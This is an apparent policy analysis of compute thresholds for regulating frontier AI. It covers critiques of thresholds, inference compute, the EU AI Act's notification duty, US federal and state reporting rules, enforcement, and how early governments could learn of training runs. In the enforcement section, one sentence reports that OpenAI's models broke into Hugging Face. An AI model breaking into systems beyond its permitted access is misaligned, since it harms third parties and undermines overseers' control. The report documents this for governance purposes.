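Hooker, a computer scientist, argues that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for any fixed threshold to track. She points to small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, she found a growing number of large models scoring below the best small one. She attributes much of this to cleaner data and better training methods, which let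 developers do more with less compute.

She also argues that some harms are already present far below the thresholds. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, even well below 10^25 FLOP. The thresholds therefore do little to address harms from models already in use, and are based on a belief that larger future models will bring new dangers. In her view, researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so governments should specify which future risks they have in mind. She would replace the single number with an index that combines several measures.

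Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about the role of compute thresholds, which they regard only as a first filter. They argue that algorithmic progress has been gradual enough for regulators to update the threshold. They also expect post-training to improve models generally but not to move a small model several generations ahead, partly because some of the methods work better on large models. Pistillo and co-authors largely agree. They accept that compute cannot capture every risk and want the law to include other criteria and a power to update the threshold.

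Hooker's comparisons are weaker evidence than they first appear, because they count parameters rather than compute. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2×10^23 FLOP, while training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes 4.2×10^23. The smaller model used more compute, so a supporter of compute thresholds would not be surprised if it performed better. Her examples are also open models well below the frontier, where compute explains much less of the difference in performance.

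On post-training, though, later developments have supported Hooker's position. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. With the growth of reinforcement learning, it is no longer safe to assume that post-training uses so little compute. The European Commission now counts post-training too, which partly fixes the problem.

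A threshold on training compute does not account for inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer questions. A model can reason for longer, or produce many answers and pick the best, without any further training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could raise a model below the threshold to the level of those above it. Returns from extra inference compute often flatten out, and a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times more might be unable to use most of it. But the same essay describes a case where performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase.

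If the total included inference compute, whether a model crossed the threshold would depend on how people used it as well as on how the developer built it. The same model could be below the threshold when it answers a customer's email and above it when it spends a week on a research problem. Pistillo and co-authors note that developers rarely publish figures on inference compute, which makes such a rule even harder to write. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* tentatively suggests keeping a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for pre-training and adding a second, lower one. A lower threshold would cover more of the models that heavy inference could make dangerous, but also more harmless ones.

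*Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the current compute-based rules and found that none attaches a duty to inference. It still describes training compute as a useful first screen, but one that cannot govern what happens after training. Hooker's critique is a good reason to review a reporting threshold often and to have another way of reaching models below it. It gives much less reason to drop the threshold, because her alternative index includes performance measures that are unavailable before training.

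### Much lower levels for an international halt

Some proposals would use compute thresholds to stop large training runs altogether. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify threshold levels. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the lowest levels. The institute is an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it can be made safe. The other three proposals with levels are by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti, and Aguirre.

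| Proposal | Licensing or monitoring above | Prohibition above | Time for the example cluster to reach the prohibited level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah | No level given | 10^25 FLOP | 2.9 days |
| Miotti | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 289 days |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 289 days |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the reasoning behind the lowest thresholds. Developers would have to declare any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, get approval in advance and accept monitoring. Larger runs would be illegal, as would post-training above 10^23 FLOP. People could keep using existing models. A run at the 10^24 limit would cost around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much compute.

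The institute notes that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence. Scaling laws don't provide the answer because they predict a model's errors on text and assume that algorithms and data stay the same. The institute also thought that existing models might be close to some dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research on their own. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the sensible response is to brake hard.

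The institute's strict limit also allows for delay, because the agreement might take one or two years to come into force. The institute cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about three-fold a year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP when the agreement takes effect would match one trained with 3×10^24 to 9×10^24 FLOP today. The institute believes recent progress has been much faster, which would make even this limit less cautious than it looks.

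The institute admits that low thresholds are harder to enforce. It would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s, but concedes that inspectors probably couldn't find all of them. It calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, long enough for someone to notice. That figure assumes that every chip delivers its full 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about five years, leaving even more time for detection. The lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP is easier to cross in secret, since the same 16 chips would reach it in 18 days at 40% utilisation.

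These levels follow from the purpose of the agreement. Setting a prohibition's threshold too high could lead to an irreversible catastrophe, so the institute accepts a large loss of useful AI to avoid that risk. A reporting rule that misses a model does less harm, because the government can lower the threshold later. A reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP would also cover a great many small developers, and more than 200 models had already passed 10^23 FLOP when Pistillo and co-authors wrote. Someone who shares the institute's fears has good reason to support its limits, but those limits are a poor guide for an agency that only wants to know about the largest runs.

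### Whether capability should replace compute

In 2026 the argument shifted towards replacing compute triggers with capability triggers. Under Executive Order 14409, the American government began building a system in which officials use classified tests to decide which models to review before release. A rival bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, keeps a threshold of 10^26 operations. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the difficulty with each approach.

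A developer can stay below a compute threshold and still make a model more dangerous through post-training that takes little compute, or use better algorithms to match the capability of a model above the threshold. A capability trigger depends on what the model can do, regardless of how much compute the developer used. If the law defines the trigger relative to other models, it can also stay current without revision. *Frontier AI Auditing*, for example, defines frontier AI as models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests.

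Compute is attractive as a threshold mainly because developers can tell in advance whether the rule applies. De Mooy, a policy consultant, thinks they should be able to predict this before a training run ends, which they cannot do if the trigger is a secret test. For decades, the American government published the key lengths at which encryption products became subject to export controls but kept its assessment methods secret. As a similar compromise for AI, it could publish a compute or capability threshold and classify only the detailed tests.

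Even public tests are an unreliable basis for a legal duty. Pistillo and co-authors note that a model may score well because the questions were in its training data, and that several competing tests are meant to measure the same ability. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree about whether the law covers a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests can only check for dangers that someone has thought of, so it rejects them as the primary trigger.

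Cost is another problem. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article written soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, argues that without a compute threshold every new model would need expensive tests to find out whether the rule applied. Large companies could afford these tests more easily than start-ups. This argument is strongest against detailed tests for dangerous abilities. A rule that relied on a few general benchmarks would cost much less, but those benchmarks are a weaker measure of danger and are easier to manipulate.

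De Mooy would accept either compute or capability as a first screen, provided that officials also test for dangerous capabilities, watch for significant changes after training and can update the criteria. But a capability trigger for reports due before training would have to rely on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable because forecasters disagree widely. Compute therefore has to trigger the reports due before training. Capability can serve as a second trigger for models below the compute threshold, though a government would learn about those models only after someone had trained and tested them.

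## When existing rules require a report

In Europe and the United States, only the EU's AI Act now requires a developer to tell a government about a particular training run because of its size. The US Commerce Department proposed two rules with a similar effect in 2024 but does not appear to have finalized either. California, New York and Illinois use training compute to decide which developers their laws cover, but they require those developers to disclose information about releases and accidents rather than individual training runs.

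| Rule | Threshold | Who reports | What starts the clock | Deadline | Do plans count? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Developer | The model meets the threshold, or it becomes known that it will | Two weeks at most | Yes, once the crossing is known | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110, models | 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for mainly biological data) | Developer | Developing a model or showing intent to | None fixed | Yes | Revoked January 2025 |
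| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10^20 FLOP/s peak | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | Acquisition, development or possession | None fixed | Not before development starts | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce proposal, quarterly reports | Run above 10^26 FLOP, or cluster above 10^20 FLOP/s | Developer or cluster owner | The quarterly date | 15 January, April, July and October | Yes, six months ahead | Never final |
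| Commerce proposal, cloud providers | Commerce to decide; 10^26 FLOP meanwhile | Provider with a foreign customer | A deal that could lead to training, or knowledge of it | 15 days | Yes, through the deal | Apparently never final |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Developer | Release, or discovery of an incident | At release; 15 days for incidents | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Developer | Release, or an incident | At release; 72 hours for incidents | No | Takes effect January 2027 |
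| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Developer | Release, or an incident | At release; 72 hours for incidents | No | Takes effect January 2027, partly 2028 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | Cluster operator, if asked | A customer's use of enough compute to train a covered model | On the attorney general's request | Yes, the operator had to ask | Vetoed 2024 |
| Executive Order 14409 | None; classified tests | Developer, voluntarily | A coming release | Up to 30 days before release | Only plans to release | Signed June 2026 |

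### The European duty starts with knowledge

Article 51 of the AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that it does once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the developer to report within two weeks after the model meets the condition in Article 51 or after "it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52*, text as amended up to 27 July 2026).

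Developers will usually know that a training run will cross the 10^25 threshold before it does, because an advance estimate well above the threshold makes this clear. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, attributes this to the planning that goes into large runs.

Suppose a developer decides on 1 February 2027 to train a model that needs 1.2×10^26 FLOP, starting on 1 March on the example cluster. It has to notify the Commission by 15 February, two weeks before training begins. The run passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold on 3 March and ends on 4 April. If the notice period started only when the run crossed the threshold, the deadline would be 17 March, when training would be about half done.

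The article does not define when it "becomes known" that a model will meet the threshold. A developer that has fixed the size of its model and booked the chips plainly knows, but one still choosing between several designs, some of them below 10^25, may not. A tentative plan probably does not trigger the duty to notify, because the developer must know that the threshold *will* be met. A company that wanted to delay its notification could therefore try to keep its plans tentative on paper.

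The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. If the developer also argues that its model is an exception and the Commission is not convinced, the model keeps its classification. The article does not require the developer to wait for an answer before training, so the duty to notify is not a licensing requirement.

The Commission can also designate a model without a notification, either when it learns of one that the developer should have reported or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. A developer whose model the Commission has designated under the Act's wider criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

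The duty to notify the Commission probably doesn't cover models that developers train for purely internal use, because the Act regulates companies that put models on the EU market. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What the American federal government tried

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created two reporting duties. A company developing a model above the threshold, or showing an intent to develop one, had to give the government information "on an ongoing basis". Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, whatever they used it for. A proposed rule published in the Federal Register (2024) restates both duties and would have put them on a regular schedule.

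The order's limit for clusters was a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s, within one data centre and with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. The example cluster reaches exactly that peak at its 16-bit speed. The later proposal required more than 10^20 FLOP/s, so the cluster would be one chip short if officials used that speed. But the proposal did not name a number format, and the cluster would be well above the limit at its 8-bit speed.

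The order set no recurring reporting dates. The Commerce Department began on 26 January 2024 with a compulsory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industries important to national defence, so the government could collect this information without a new act of Congress.

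In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed turning the survey into a quarterly reporting requirement. American companies and anyone located in the United States would have had to notify the bureau by email if they were conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above the limit, or planned to do either within six months. Notifications would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, and the one due in April would have had to include everything planned until 15 October.

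That first email could have been brief. The bureau would then have sent questions about the training, the physical and digital security around it, who owned and held the model's parameters, and the results of any tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven days to answer follow-up questions. After reporting an activity, it would have had to write to the bureau in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to report.

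The six-month view can produce a later report than the EU's two-week deadline, depending on when the company makes its plan. If the developer in the earlier example already intended its March run on 15 January, Commerce would have received notice about six weeks before training began. If it decided on 1 February, its next report would have been due on 15 April, eleven days after the run ended. The EU rule avoids this gap because its two weeks start when the developer knows that the run will cross the threshold. But planning a run is an easier test to meet than knowing that it will cross a threshold, so Commerce would probably have received reports of more runs that never happened.

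The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies were above its thresholds, and that all the new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If there were 15 respondents, each would spend an average of about 330 hours a year, or roughly two months of one person's work. That labor would cost very little compared with a training run of 10^26 operations.

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as neither enacted nor final. No American company currently has to report to the federal government under the proposal, but the Defense Production Act is still in place, so a later administration could revive it.

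In January 2024, Commerce also proposed a rule for cloud providers with foreign customers. Providers would have had to verify those customers' identities and report any transaction that resulted or could result in a foreign person training a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce defined such models, Order 14110 set the threshold at 10^26 operations on a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s. Providers would have had 15 days to report, counted from the transaction or from learning of it.

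That proposal came closest to making the sale of compute, rather than its use, the event that triggers the reporting deadline. A provider would have had to report a deal that "could" lead to such training, including one that met this test only after the customer changed its order. The proposal covered only foreign customers, so providers would not have had to report a domestic start-up renting the same chips.

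The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalised this rule either. The part about identifying customers is also based on a January 2021 executive order, which the repeal of Order 14110 did not affect, so the department may still have a legal basis for it.

### State laws that count compute but need no notice

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", defined as persons who have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year is "large" and has more duties. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main obligations, none of which is to report a training run to the state.

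Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a model, and must protect and inform whistleblowers. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

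The compute threshold determines which developers the law covers. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, a developer that meets the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold must provide little more than a high-level transparency report and incident reports. The law sets no standard for the transparency report.

New York and Illinois followed the same design. According to the law firm briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), the Illinois law closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of California's law and of New York's RAISE Act as amended in 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the New York law's effective date as 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law, SB 315, on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some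 duties starting a year later.

Deadlines differ most for incident reports. California allows 15 days, while New York's original bill allowed 72 hours, according to CCIA, a trade association for technology companies. New York's amended law keeps the 72-hour deadline, and Illinois also chose 72 hours. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that first passed the state senate, starts the 72 hours when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

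The example run again lasts from 1 March to 4 April 2027, and here a large developer begins using the model internally in June and releases it in September. In Illinois, the company is a frontier developer from 1 March at the latest, because the definition includes anyone who "initiates the training". It doesn't have to send the state anything about the run that day, or on 29 March, when the total passes 10^26 FLOP. The state might first hear of the model in one of the three-monthly summaries of risk from internal use, perhaps in the summer. The European Commission should have known since February, and the public would hear in September.

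One provision in Illinois could give earlier warning. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A company training its first model above 10^26 FLOP would have to file before it started training there, so officials would learn of a new developer. Once the company had a statement on file, that duty alone would not require it to announce later runs. WXXI News, in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026), reports that New York has required developers to register since November 2026.

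This seems deliberate. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus among state and foreign regulators of frontier AI on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. A law with that aim has to specify which developers it covers, and a compute threshold is an easy way to do so. Regulators don't need the date of each run for that purpose. The laws also reach far beyond their states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that they apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states.

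All three may yet lose force. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports.

### Asking the cluster operator, or waiting for the release

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required more than its successor. A developer would have had to send the state attorney general a redacted copy of its safety plan before starting to train a covered model. The bill would also have imposed duties on operators of clusters with a peak of at least 10^20 FLOP/s, such as the example cluster.

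When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator had to collect the customer's identity and business purpose and assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator had to check again each time the customer returned for a similar amount. It also had to keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly.

The trigger therefore depended on how much computing a customer could do, whatever its purpose. A customer renting the example cluster for a month to serve chatbot users would have had to answer the same questions as one training a model, since either contract would provide enough compute for 10^26 FLOP. This sensibly avoids relying on the customer's own account of its work. But the operator had to hand over its records only when the attorney general asked for them, and an attorney general who had never heard of a customer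 had little reason to ask. If operators had been required to forward each positive assessment, the same checks would have produced an early report.

The current federal approach instead reviews models at the end of development, before release. This review, under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is voluntary (Ropes & Gray, 2026), and the National Security Agency administers the classified tests. The order contains no compute threshold and lets the agency's director determine which models it covers (Crowell & Moring).

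TechTarget describes the offer as up to 30 days of government access before the developer gives the model to its wider group of trusted partners. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* says the president withdrew an earlier version over worries about American competitiveness.

The thirty-day review gives officials time to test the finished model, but it is voluntary and begins only when a developer is preparing a release. The developer in the example would offer access in August, four months after training ended and two months after its staff began using the model. TechTarget doubts that participation will be voluntary in practice for companies that sell to the government. If it isn't, the order may be more effective than its text suggests.

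### Enforcement so far

The European duty to notify applied for a year before anyone could enforce it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). According to Stan (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026), the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can evaluate a model before release and restrict its market access.

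The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because 29 August was a Saturday.

One set of requests concerned model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq's list of subjects does not include training compute or late notifications.

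Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list, and no count of notifications seems to be public. Nobody outside the Commission can therefore tell whether developers notify before training, within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or not at all. Including each model's notification date in the list would answer this without revealing trade secrets, which the article protects.

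It is also unclear how many of the AI Office's staff work on these models. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* mentions outside support from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford. The panel's alerts can lead the Commission to designate a model that nobody reported.

The way the Commission learned of accidents in 2026 gives some reason to doubt reports that rely on the company alone. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament as a member, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

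The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes another incident, in May 2026, that OpenAI did not report. It attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about which incidents are legally reportable. A compute threshold is less open to interpretation, so developers may comply with it better, but the phrase "becomes known" is still somewhat ambiguous.

By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups. The groups object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including those about compute use.

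California's law has been in force longer, but the state has published less about how it works. In early 2026 the Office of Emergency Services had contact details for reports but no finished reporting system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The 15 days start when a company "discovers" an incident, but the law does not define that word, so the same article advises companies to define it themselves. The office must begin publishing anonymised summaries of incidents by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

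SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's whistleblower protections help, but a company doesn't break the law by starting a run of 10^26 FLOP without telling anyone, so an employee who sees this happen has no violation to report.

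*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable. It calls SB 53 a critical first step that trusts companies to design their own safety practices while public bodies verify their claims. But a year after the law passed, the report still treats several basic matters as choices for California to make, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents. It recommends that the state strengthen its capacity for evaluations, ensure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

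California is already reconsidering the law. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors and an executive order that convened an expert group to recommend how to strengthen the state's AI safety rules. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that the order also raises the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies. These verifiers could see a company preparing a training run, but they would need an explicit duty to tell the state about it.

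## The time between requesting compute and using it

A developer needs chips before it can train a model, so someone outside the company often hears of a large project months before training starts. The request-to-use interval is the time between the developer's request for compute and the start of the training that uses it. If the interval is long, a government could learn of a run from the request instead of waiting for the run's operations to accumulate. In 2026, the interval ranges from a year or more for a developer waiting for a new data centre to perhaps a few days for one that already has the chips.

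### From the budget to the first training step

The slowest way to get compute starts with raising money. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the hardware behind AI, describes what followed in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips (the industry measures large orders by the electricity they draw). They lent another $15.2 billion for five data centres before construction began. The chips arrive in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. The lenders expect to have paid out about $24 billion, or roughly 70% of the money for chips, by summer 2027, about 20 months after the announcement.

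Training could start much sooner, because the first racks were arriving by August 2026, nine months after the announcement. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of data centres held the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At that ratio, if a one-gigawatt order arrived in sixteen equal stages, the first two would match the example cluster. A developer could therefore finish a run of 10^26 FLOP with most of its order still undelivered.

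Construction takes up most of the wait for a new site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes a database that tracks large American sites through satellite images and building permits. The time from the start of construction to a full gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, although the one-year figure was xAI's projection for its Colossus 2 site in Tennessee. Epoch AI's later overview, *AI data centers*, puts the time from empty land to operation at less than two years for the largest sites. Anyone watching construction therefore has at least several months' notice of new capacity, and often more than a year.

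Epoch AI assumes by default that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. It estimates a later date if the cooling or power isn't ready. Installation alone can be faster. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it. By late 2025 this had fallen to weeks.

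Renting a working cluster removes nearly all of that wait. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take all of Colossus 1, an existing data centre owned by SpaceX, which had acquired xAI. According to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026), Anthropic expected to have more than 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month". Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's share prospectus, which describes capacity increasing through May and June. Negotiations must have started before the announcement, but the companies do not appear to have published when. Officials who learned of the deal from the announcement would have had a few weeks' notice at most.

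Smaller customers can get chips even faster. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) report in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers billed on-demand machines in units from seconds to hours, and reserved machines in units from days to months. These billing units don't indicate how long a customer waits for the machines. A customer who wants tens of thousands of connected chips will rarely find them available immediately.

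Once the cluster works, the developer usually tests its training software and tries out designs on smaller models. There seem to be no public figures for how long this takes. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) notes that total compute use can be two to four times that of the training itself, because developers refine a model repeatedly. If the final run takes 29 days on the example cluster, the other work would occupy the same chips for roughly another 29 to 87 days, and much of that probably comes before the final run. The developer could also do this work on older chips while waiting for the new ones, then start the final run soon after delivery.

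Seferis and Fist (2026) say in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that the main run typically lasts about 100 days, and they assume that no developer would accept a run longer than about 18 months. On the example cluster, a 100-day run would total 3.5×10^26 FLOP and pass 10^26 on day 29. Even a report sent on the first day of training would therefore arrive four weeks before the run passed 10^26 FLOP.

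### The argument that providers learn early

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to make compute providers check the identity of their largest customers, preferably before those customers crossed a compute threshold. They recognized that a provider can't be sure in advance which customers will cross it, because a customer's total use becomes apparent only as the chip-hours accumulate.

They argued that in practice the provider would know anyway. Chips are scarce, so a customer who needs thousands of them has to ask ahead. The customer also wants them in one connected cluster, because chips working on the same model constantly exchange results, and slow connections between sites would delay them. The customer therefore can't quietly collect spare machines from several places. An order worth tens of millions of dollars also usually goes through a sales team, which already has reason to find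 out who the customer is and whether it can pay.

A provider would notice an order large enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues calculate that such a run takes about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, although at 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the same number of chips at the same utilisation would need only 57 days. Seferis and Fist add that customers must declare the number of machines and the duration up front so that the provider can reserve the machines.

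In one respect, the argument fits the 2026 market even better than the 2023 market. Supply is tight, and Epoch AI reports that the price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. The largest contracts are now worth billions of dollars, so neither a provider nor its bankers could overlook the customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), for example, gives a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

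But scarcity has also weakened the argument, because developers now secure capacity years ahead. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that converts other chips into H100s by peak speed. At 40% utilisation, a data centre of that size could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP every ten days, or more than a hundred over three years. SpaceX received one large order in the spring of 2026 and would need no further order before any of those runs. A government can still use Egan and Heim's reasoning to identify who has the capacity, which was their main purpose, but no longer to tell when a particular run is coming.

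Customers' caution can also shorten the notice. Contrary Research, an investor's research arm, describes a market in which providers mainly sell compute on long contracts that require the customer to pay whether or not it uses the chips. Many customers won't sign until they have seen the chips in place. A reporting duty that starts when the contract is signed would then start when the cluster is nearly ready, even if the provider and customer had been talking for months.

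### What the developer itself knows

Recital 112 of the EU's AI Act, part of the Act's explanatory text, makes a similar argument about developers. Training a general-purpose model takes "considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", so developers can know whether a model will meet the threshold "before the training is completed" (as quoted by Mishcon de Reya).

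A developer that realised on the second-last day of a run that it would cross the threshold would still know before completion, so the recital doesn't establish that every developer will know before the first step. It does give reason to expect a notification during training, and often before training starts.

The recital's reasoning has held up better than Egan and Heim's because it doesn't depend on the developer ordering compute from outside. A company with a million chips still has to decide how many to use for its next model and for how long. Article 52's two-week deadline depends on that decision, whether the chips are new, rented or already installed.

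The reasoning is weaker for a developer that can easily change the allocation. Suppose it gives a run 20,000 H100s for 100 days, enough for 6.9×10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Halfway through, the results are good and it adds another 20,000. This raises the expected total to 1.04×10^26 FLOP, although the original plan was well under 10^26. In 2023 a customer might have had to wait months for the extra chips, but a developer with a large pool can take them from another project.

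### One large order from a new customer

Advance notice works best when an unknown developer orders a whole cluster. Suppose a start-up signs a contract for the example cluster on 1 March 2027 and, as in the Colossus 1 deal, gets access within the month. It spends April on tests and trial runs, starts the main run on 1 May and passes 10^26 FLOP on 30 May. The provider would know about the order two months before training starts and three months before the run crosses the threshold. If the provider had 15 days to report the contract, as the Commerce Department once proposed for foreign customers, officials would know by 16 March.

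The margin depends on the start-up needing April for preparation. If it has already tested its design elsewhere and begins training on 1 April, officials get about two weeks. That is enough time to ask who the company is and how it will protect the model, but an evaluation that takes four weeks to set up would have to be finished during training.

If the start-up needs a new data centre, the notice grows to a year or more, and outsiders other than the provider also know about the plan. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites for Anthropic, these include a developer that owns the site, a cloud company called Fluidstack that rents the buildings, lenders, and Google, which has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. An unknown company could hardly arrange all this in secret. It would also struggle to do so without a record of revenue or a rich guarantor, so such customers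 are probably rare. But a government would learn the most from their orders, because it would find out about an AI developer as well as a training run.

### Capacity added in small steps

Egan and Heim recognised that some customers would buy more compute over time until they crossed the threshold. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s and adds another 10,000 at the start of each 30-day month, all for the same run. At $1.80 an hour per chip, each addition raises the customer's monthly bill by about $13 million. The run passes 10^26 FLOP after 118 days, by which time the customer is renting 40,000 chips.

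No single order in this sequence looks like a run of that size. The first 10,000 chips alone would take 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and by the time the last batch arrives, training has been going on for three months. The customer requests that batch only four weeks before the run crosses the threshold. A provider that adds up the customer's chip-hours would see the total approaching the threshold, and Egan and Heim proposed alerts at set shares of it for this purpose. The provider might also get a hint earlier, since the customer will want the new chips next to the old ones and may ask it to reserve space.

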